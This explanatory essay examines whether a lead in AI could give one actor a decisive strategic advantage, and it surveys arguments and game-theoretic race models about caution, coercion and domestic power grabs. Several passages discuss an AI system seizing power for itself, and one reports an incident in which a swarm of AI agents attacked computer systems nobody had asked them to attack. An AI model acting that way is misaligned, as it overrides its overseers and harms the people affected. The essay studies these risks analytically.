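# Decisive Strategic Advantage in AI: Incentives for Caution and Aggression

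## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals so large that whoever holds it could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asked whether one project to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. The idea has since moved into policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the stakes in terms from international relations. States now exist in "anarchy", with no authority above them, and a state with a decisive advantage could replace this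 with a hierarchy.

Whether anyone can get such an advantage is a separate question from how the prospect of it affects people's behaviour. A government that believed it was attainable might hurry, or might slow down because it could do so safely. It might threaten its rivals or leave them alone.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the leading project (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

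A decisive strategic advantage depends on how far an actor's AI is ahead of the next competitor's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability: a system at level 30 might dominate a world whose next-best system is at level 15, yet give its owner little advantage over a rival only slightly behind. A country could therefore build extremely capable AI and still have no decisive advantage. A single party must also control the capability. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that AI systems could together outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone the advantage, if different parties controlled the copies.

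Even a large advantage may not be sufficient. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political results it fought for. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off every attempt at contact with Stone Age technology. The island is a weaker example because, as Mateusz concedes, industrial countries have little to gain there. But both cases show that whether an advantage is sufficient depends partly on what the stronger side is willing to do and what losses it will accept.

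Bostrom separated the question of whether a project will get a decisive strategic advantage from the question of whether it will then use it to rule, and he gave reasons why a human group might hold the advantage and not act. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale objects that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count, and so includes "plausible political will" in the definition. pimpale's example is an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which might be decisive for a terrorist group but worthless to a democracy. The example is good, but this definition partly answers the question of whether a leader would use a decisive advantage, so Bostrom's version is more useful here.

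Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Bostrom's definition sets no duration. The difference matters because a holder who expects the advantage to expire has a reason to use it soon.

### Neighbouring ideas

An ordinary lead is the gap, in time or capability, between the front-runner and the next competitor. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece, puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year. A lead of that size may help American companies sell more software, but it does not let the United States dictate to China.

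A first-mover advantage is the extra benefit of developing or using a technology before others do. It can be large and still leave everyone else independent. It also may not go to the inventor. The same article argues that the economic gain from AI goes to whoever first spreads it through industry, and that China may be ahead in doing so.

Military superiority over one rival comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, and writers on AI often conflate the two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does so in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, and an American-led coalition of similar size destroyed it in about 100 hours of ground fighting. This is good evidence that technology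 can beat numbers on a battlefield, but much weaker evidence about world domination, because Iraq was a single country without nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even very advanced states can impose on others. Whether AI could remove that check is disputed. Short of that, a state might become strong enough to win any war but still expect heavy losses. Mateusz classes this as a non-decisive advantage, and it may be more likely than a decisive one.

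Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, and he allowed that a universal, self-enforcing moral code might qualify. A decisive advantage can lead to a singleton, since the holder could stop everyone else from catching up. But the holder could choose not to form one, and states could form one by agreeing to a world government without anyone first holding a decisive advantage.

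### Why a lead of months might matter

Leads in earlier technologies seldom gave anyone control of the world. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* acknowledges that even during the Industrial Revolution, which concentrated power in a few nations, several of them were always near enough to the front to keep one another in check. The case for treating AI differently is that it might be used to improve itself.

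Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at every such activity could design an even better machine.

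*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out mathematics that shows why timing could matter so much. Let A be the capability of an AI system. If A grows in proportion to its size (dA/dt = kA), growth is exponential, and a competitor six months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability, about 71% if capability doubles every year. If A feeds back on itself more strongly (dA/dt = kA^r, with r above 1), growth is faster than exponential, and a competitor six months behind has a smaller and smaller fraction of the leader's capability. Ord therefore lists a greater chance of a winner-take-all outcome among the dangers of AI that improves AI.

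He also expects something to stop such growth eventually, perhaps a ceiling on capability. If both competitors face the same ceiling, the laggard would reach it some months after the leader, so the leader's decisive advantage is temporary unless it uses those months to stop the laggard from catching up.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how wide a lead could be. It draws on estimates of how strongly AI progress responds to research effort. Above 1 on the paper's scale, progress accelerates once AI does all the research, and the central estimates for three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks, so a rival five weeks behind would trail by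 what is now a year. Whether those conditions would hold is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and list several possible constraints, including the computing power that experiments need and training runs that last months. Still, the automation has begun. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August.

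In a 2014 dissent contributed to Katja Grace's guide, AI researcher Paul Christiano said he thought this scenario unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The leading companies now have far larger budgets, so they would need a smaller jump, but this doesn't address his point that technologies usually spread.

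### Caution toward the technology, restraint toward rivals

People who ask whether a leader would be "cautious or aggressive" are usually asking two things at once. The first is whether the leader would spend time on safety (caution) or skimp on it to go faster (haste). The second is whether it would respect its rivals' independence (restraint) or use threats or force against them (coercion). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of racing includes both, since a racer avoids anything that slows its own work and also tries to slow its competitors.

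A developer can be cautious about its technology and still coerce others. A laboratory with a year's lead might spend the whole year making sure its system does what its operators intend, then use it to shut down every other AI project on Earth because the others might be less careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, coined the term "pivotal act" for a step of this sort, as pimpale recounts. The laboratory's caution about the technology would be its motive for coercing the entire world. So an outsider can infer rather little from a company's good record on safety testing about how it would treat competitors it could overpower. Haste without coercion is more familiar, as when a firm rushes a product to market.

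Restraint also comes in degrees, and Patell and Guest deliberately use a minimal definition. By their definition, a restrained United States would not threaten the survival of other nations even if its AI made that easy. They call the opposite "trampling". A government could meet their definition of restraint and still drive very hard bargains.

### Before the advantage and after it

A leader's incentives differ before and after it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Before anyone has one, a rival may catch up while the leader spends time on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this pressure to race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each of two states scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1 to account for catastrophic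 risks, and the lone racer's score to 3 because winning might not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

That is true only in the strict sense. In the amended game, a state still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better (1 against 0) if its rival races. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper relies more on the argument that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

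A decisive strategic advantage could make a leader more careful with its AI systems, because it can spend a month on testing without risking being overtaken. It could also make the leader more willing to coerce its rivals, since they can do little in return.

The claim that a holder loses little by being cautious assumes that the advantage is secure and that the holder knows it. If the advantage might not last, the holder still has a reason to act quickly. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a country that reached AGI first might be tempted to attack before its rivals reached it too. pimpale likewise expects an actor willing to dominate to take the first workable opportunity, because waiting gives competitors time.

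The line also limits what anyone can infer from conduct today. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a leading state may struggle to convince others that it will keep a promise of restraint. Losses that would deter it now, such as a damaged reputation or a large sum of money, may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power. Its intentions can also change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want more as more comes within reach.

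### Who might hold it

Bostrom distinguished the people who work on an AI project from those who control it, who may be a much smaller group. Control may also change hands late in the project.

For a state, the gain would be security from every foreign enemy and the power to set the terms of world order. The terms Aschenbrenner suggests are fairly mild. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his proposal that a United States sure of winning should offer China and others non-interference and shared benefits in return for rules against the spread of the technology. The risks begin before a state has the advantage, because rivals who see it coming may attack to prevent it. A state that hurries may also lose control of the AI, which, as Rendall and colleagues warn, could then end up on top of the hierarchy. Anyone else who seeks the advantage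 also risks losing control of the AI in this way.

A firm could gain a commanding position in the world economy and, in principle, independence from any government, though its own government is the obvious obstacle. A July 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, *AI wars*, describes the leading laboratories' bets as lose-lose, because they forfeit vast sums if they are wrong about superintelligence, and Washington may insist on monopolising what they have built if they are right. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano similarly thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. Foreign governments may not see much of a distinction between a firm and its government. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a private company's Go-playing system, as a sign of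 American state power.

The third possibility is a faction inside a state or a firm, such as a group of executives, a military clique or one employee with the right access. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, warned in September 2026 of superintelligences that obey "a tiny handful of people", in a post that CBS News quoted. A faction could gain command of its own organisation and then of much else. Chan and colleagues explain that AI might make this easier because a ruler who has automated the main functions of the state needs fewer people to cooperate. But a faction that fails can expect prison or worse, and it has to work in secret. According to pimpale, a state can reveal a weapon and get its way by threat alone, whereas a hidden capability, such as a drone swarm that a laboratory conceals from its government, is useful only if its owners deploy it.

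## Arguments over whether a leader would use its advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed reasons a group of people with a decisive strategic advantage might not form a singleton. Most are reasons to leave things as they are. They are weaker for a leader that expects to lose its advantage. A lead in AI could end sooner than Bostrom's main example, the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years.

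### Bostrom's reasons for holding back

People and governments usually get less benefit from each extra unit of wealth or power, so they turn down large gambles. Bostrom wrote that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. On average this gamble breaks even, so a state that valued territory strictly by its size would be indifferent. If value instead rises with the square root of size, ten times the territory is worth only about 3.2 times as much, and the state should gamble only if its chance of success is above about 32%.

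That calculation assumes the state keeps its territory if it does nothing. If it expects a 50% chance that a rival will overtake it and take everything, doing nothing is worth 0.5, and the gamble is the better choice at any chance of success above 16%. The numbers are invented, but any leader that expects to lose by waiting will accept worse odds. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason for restraint only while the leader's position is safe.

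Bostrom also noted that people often don't try to maximise anything. They stop when they have enough, refuse certain acts whatever the consequences, or do what their role seems to require. A government that is content because it is secure will not stay content if it expects to lose that security. Moral refusals should be more likely to last when time is short, because they don't depend on the consequences of waiting, but they are not completely reliable. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike in the 1940s, an idea that Bostrom thought now seems close to silly or obscene.

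Uncertainty also discourages a leader from using its advantage. Even successful revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate before taking an irreversible, unprecedented step. Waiting to learn more is normally sensible, but if the chance to act will disappear, waiting is irreversible too, and uncertainty alone no longer favours either choice. A leader with a superintelligent adviser might also be less uncertain than past revolutionaries.

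Internal coordination problems are the reason for restraint that weakens least when a leader is running out of time to act. Bostrom imagined a group of 100 people in which 60 could take power and disenfranchise the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the other 25, and 20 of the 35 to the other 15. Everyone in the original group therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules, even when a foreign rival starts to catch up. The foreign threat may lead people to set aside their suspicions for a while, but each of them could still lose everything afterwards.

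Bostrom last considered the losses that a takeover would involve. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have brought almost unthinkable losses, even for a country with a nuclear monopoly. He then imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade their people to give up their weapons voluntarily. Such a country would find a first strike much more tempting. He concluded that a future power with a large enough advantage from superintelligence was more likely to form a singleton, and he didn't think this was necessarily bad. If the aim were a fair and representative world government, he was not sure that anyone would have a convincing moral objection.

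He thought an AI system acting for itself might have none of these inhibitions. It might value every additional resource as much as the last, follow no rule against seizing power, and see more clearly what would happen if it tried. If it were a single unified agent, it would also have no coalition to hold together. That condition is doubtful because developers run many copies of their systems at once, but some recent evidence suggests that copies can cooperate closely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at his own company. The agents were far from holding a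 decisive advantage, so the incident is evidence only about whether AI systems would fall out with each other as human conspirators might.

### The case for getting ahead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for a large lead partly because it would let the leader be cautious. He expects serious problems in controlling AI during an intelligence explosion. The leader might need to stop for six months to check that its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it more reliable. A leader two years ahead could "cash in" some of that time to do so, but a rival only two months behind would pass it.

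Aschenbrenner sees little hope in an AI treaty. He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons. Cheating would have gained a country little then, because the other side could still have retaliated even after a crash programme to build more bombs. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win outright, so neither side could safely trust the other to comply.

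Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that democracies should lead together. They would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, and cooperate on defence and safety testing. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei believes that an army with powerful AI could outmatch one three years behind as Second World War Marines would outmatch medieval swordsmen, but he wants the coalition to grow mainly by making membership attractive and exclusion disadvantageous. This approach falls somewhere between restraint and coercion, because members would try to keep outsiders weak without threatening to invade them.

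Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the American lead in AI. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States does little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects a race that close to make companies release products without adequate safety testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

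The company also argues that it matters who is ahead. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures support the claim that American laboratories are currently more careful, but they are much weaker evidence about what either government would do with a decisive advantage.

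The argument holds only if a rival is close behind and unwilling to slow down, and the leader is the safer of the two. The leader must also keep control of its AI, which Amadori and colleagues call a central assumption of the view that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate. Finally, the leader must use its lead to work on safety.

There are reasons to doubt that a leader would use its advantage to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A leader can slow down and still extend its lead if its rival is slow enough, but the scenario includes no American slowdown. It describes the lead as "breathing room" in which democracies can set rules. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. When Amodei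 called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump dismissed such efforts as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

Anthropic has a possible reply. It expects governments to resist safety rules when they fear falling behind, so a government with a two-year lead might be more willing to slow down than one with a lead of a few months. But Anthropic also describes the competition as an ongoing contest with no finish line. If that is right, the leader will always have some reason to preserve its lead, and may never use it to slow down.

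### How much time a lead can buy

In his September essay, Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

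These two positions are hard to reconcile. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". Both that estimate and The Cipher Brief's are well short of the year or two that Amodei wants, so he would need either a much larger lead or an agreement with China.

One answer is that slowing down may use up less of the lead than it seems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too. Anthropic's account of distillation helps explain how. If Chinese laboratories learn from American models and use them in their own research, they will progress more slowly when American models do. As an illustration, a six-month American slowdown might then shorten the lead by only three or four months. Anthropic wants to cut off Chinese access to American models, which would help build the lead but would also make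 a slowdown use up more of it.

The other route is agreement, which Amodei includes as the last step of his plan. Anthropic claims that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The *Korea Times* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to Amodei's essay by accusing him of fearmongering, and that the state-run *Global Times* described his proposals as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. A government may say such things and negotiate anyway, particularly if it is losing, but it is less likely to accept an offer of joint safety work that comes with a plan to keep it behind.

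### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence is dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI.

On the risk of losing the race, they doubt that China is racing at all. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. An American rush to stay ahead of China could therefore prompt China to start racing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted online in July 2024, similarly objected that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival.

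Aschenbrenner had already predicted that Chinese leaders would notice the leaps in capability and the trillion-dollar valuations of American companies, and would mobilise whether or not Americans talked of a race. This seems plausible, but it does not contradict Rendall and colleagues, who are describing what China does now. If China has not yet committed itself to mobilising, American policy can still affect its decision.

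Rendall and colleagues note that AI is difficult to count, unlike missiles or aircraft. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions about who was stronger, and both expect to win a war. Bauschard adds that a large American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger, which is partly why he would offer China a deal once American victory was clear, hoping to prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have most reason to attack before its defeat was certain, when it would not yet have received the offer. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait through the whole American build-up and then either accept American terms or lose a war without doing more damage than the United States could bear.

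Rendall and colleagues stress the danger of losing control most, because earlier arms races had no equivalent. Powerful AI is faster and easier to build without regard for its safety. Competitors in a race have less time for safety research, are less willing to share what they learn, and keep more secrets from the public. If several groups can build superintelligence and each judges for itself whether it is safe, the least cautious group decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they saw falling behind as the only alternative.

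A supporter of Aschenbrenner could accept all of this and say that it describes a close race, which a large lead would prevent. I think this is that side's best reply, but it ignores how the leader gets its lead. A country that is a few months ahead has to move faster than its rival for a long time before its lead reaches two years. It therefore takes the risks of haste before it has the chance to be cautious, and it may never get that chance. Export controls are a partial exception, since they widen the gap by slowing the laggard without requiring the leader to hurry.

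In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori responded to Amodei's June proposal by objecting that a coalition of democracies would still leave everyone cutting corners, and that Amodei had not addressed the risk of war. The plan Amodei published in September partly meets the first objection. It would put outside evaluators inside the leading companies and have companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, which could reduce the pressure among American laboratories. Pressure from China and the risk of war would remain.

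Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese government if China gets it first. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control. The criticism works better against the assumption that the United States would control its own AI if it were in the lead. If it might lose control, then winning the race is worth less, and so is each month of lead it gains by taking risks.

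### Seizing power at home

A decisive advantage would also tempt people inside the country or company that held it. Aschenbrenner argues for an American victory partly because he fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators in the United States as well. Amadori and colleagues similarly doubt that the winner of a race could be sure of its internal stability.

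The members of Bostrom's group of 100 restrain each other because a would-be ruler needs many of them, and each can refuse. That restraint weakens if, as Chan and colleagues explained, automation lets a ruler manage with fewer people. In his June essay, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army might carry out unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to reject. AI could also search data on a whole population to identify opponents before they organise. A plot that needs 5 people instead of 5,000 is also easier to keep secret.

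A lead large enough to protect a democracy from its foreign enemies could also leave its citizens with less protection from their own leaders. When several organisations have similar AI, a legislature or a rival company can use its own systems to detect a plot and resist it. A group with the only superintelligence faces no such opposition. If its country also has a decisive advantage over all others, no foreign government can help the people the group has overthrown.

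Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with a decisive advantage in AI would struggle to resist using it, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will be enough to restrain them. Amodei proposes more specific safeguards. He would give courts or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and guarantee anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. He doesn't think that either governments or companies can safely have full control of the technology.

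These measures would make a seizure of power harder if they were in place early enough. An off switch is of little use if the plotters control the training of the system it is supposed to stop, so outsiders need to be able to inspect how developers build their models. A race makes inspection harder to arrange because it gives governments and companies a reason to restrict who knows about their most advanced work.

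### Elected governments, autocracies and firms

The arguments so far apply differently to different leaders. What follows is reasoning from incentives, and actual leaders may not behave accordingly.

An elected government has more internal restraints on using its advantage against other countries. Courts, legislators and voters can object, and a leader who starts a disastrous war may lose office. But an elected leader has limited time in power. If a decisive advantage seems likely to fall to a successor whom the leader distrusts, the leader has a reason to hurry in addition to any pressure from foreign rivals. Elections don't clearly favour caution about the technology either, because voters can see when a rival country releases a better model but not when careful testing prevents an accident.

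An autocrat has fewer people to persuade and can expect to enjoy the gains for longer. Losing power may also mean prison or death, which makes permanent security more attractive. But the same fear can make an autocrat cautious about AI. The Korea Times reports that Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political system. Aschenbrenner also allows that the Communist Party might see AI as a threat and regulate it heavily. An autocracy could therefore control AI tightly at home and still be willing to use it against other countries. It is less clear whether its rules would address the danger of a superintelligence escaping control, or only the danger of citizens using AI against the government.

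A firm is more tempted to rush than to coerce others, because its own government stands in the way of coercion, and safety testing delays its products while competitors sell theirs. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares based on a claimed $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve the company's position. This doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong, and a leading firm can spend more time on testing than one struggling to catch up. But a leading firm's interest in caution depends partly on its competitors having to be cautious too.

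A firm that gained a decisive advantage might not need to fight its government. Amodei cites the East India Company and the large American businesses of the late nineteenth century as companies that took on some functions of a state or captured their own government. A firm that ran a country's defences, administration and research could reach a similar position through contracts, with officials agreeing to each step to avoid going without the best AI.

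## Mathematical models of leads, safety and pauses

Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead lets its holder be careful. About a decade before his essay, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and found that a leader takes more care the further ahead it is of a rival whose progress it can see. Later models support part of this, but in some of them a lead makes the laggard reckless, and in others the leader stops and lets the laggard catch up. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the worked numbers illustrate each argument rather than estimate the likelihood of a disaster.

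### How a lead buys safety

Each team in the 2013 model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

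Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can raise its own safety until the laggard is indifferent between the two:

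s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e.

If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader takes every precaution.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. The leader wins the race in both cases, but it hurries because it could be overtaken.

Enmity depends partly on what the laggard expects to happen to it if it loses. At least while the race is still on, a leader that could convince its rival that it would not use its advantage coercively would lower e, and could then be more careful with its AI. If Patell and Guest are right that promises of restraint are hard to believe, leaders have less room to be careful.

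### What the competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more. In one example, two teams have e = 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit, μ, of 2. A higher μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Risk of disaster |
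|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 1 | 0 |
| Its own capability | Half its capability | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1 | 5/12 |

If teams know nothing, they choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2e). In this example that is 1, so neither team takes a risk.

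A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), which is x/2 here. Less capable teams take more risks because they would otherwise seldom win. The more capable team still wins every race, and the higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, so the risk averages 1/3.

When both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its level of safety based only on the size of its lead. Two random capabilities between 0 and 2 are less than 1 apart in three-quarters of races, and the leader takes some risk in all of those. Across all races, its safety averages 7/12.

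If the teams' capabilities are private information, a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, a disaster is likely whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. Two strong teams will be fairly careful if they don't know they are close, but both will cut corners on safety once they find out.

This result has exceptions even in the original model. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information. With e and μ both at 0.5, for instance, the formulas give a risk of 67% with public information and 78% with private. The case where teams know nothing is also rather artificial, although Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

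Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more important exception. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. They assumed instead that a better score only makes winning more likely, to a degree that they call the decisiveness of the race, m. If a state's score is d higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)). A score 0.3 higher gives it a 57% chance when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 10. (Decisiveness in this sense is about how surely the front-runner wins. A decisive strategic advantage is about what the winner can do afterwards.)

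States usually take more risks in a more decisive race, because cutting corners improves their chances of winning more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners helps close rivals little, so the first effect outweighs the second. In one example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when the decisiveness parameter m is above about 6.

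Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive early, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help now but could become dangerous near the end of the race, particularly if an intelligence explosion turned small leads into large ones.

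### The laggard that gambles

When capabilities are public in the 2013 model, the laggard threatens to overtake the leader but never builds the AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the laggard a larger role. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they decide whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Once it reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge, it can deploy without risk. Both states receive a payoff of −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner receives 0 and the loser receives −e, where e is always less than 1.

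A simplified calculation shows when a laggard will gamble by deploying early. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 14% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 75% chance of achieving nothing, in which case it still loses. Suppose also that a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e. If e is 0.8, the expected harm is 0.8 from waiting and 0.11 + (0.75 × 0.8) = 0.71 from deploying, so the laggard deploys. If e is 0.3, the expected harm is 0.3 from waiting and about 0.34 from deploying, so it waits. A much weaker laggard, with a 2% chance of winning and the same 11% chance of disaster, waits even when e is 0.8, because the expected harm from deploying is slightly more than 0.8.

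Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern in the full model. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, an unequal race is more dangerous than a tie, and the laggard becomes more careful if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a tie is more dangerous. The leader may add to the danger by also deploying early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

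Building a large lead over a bitter, capable rival may at first make that rival more reckless, and the rival may give up only once it is far behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this result as advice to widen or narrow any particular gap. Lowering enmity is a better aim because it never increases the risk in their model.

They also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with e = 0.3, suppose deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster a little over 20%. Both states then hold back, or use the weaker version if they are level. If safety research lowers the risk to just under 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the total chance of a disaster rises. Large improvements in safety still help, but a leader that uses its lead for safety research and publishes modest results could encourage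 everyone to go faster.

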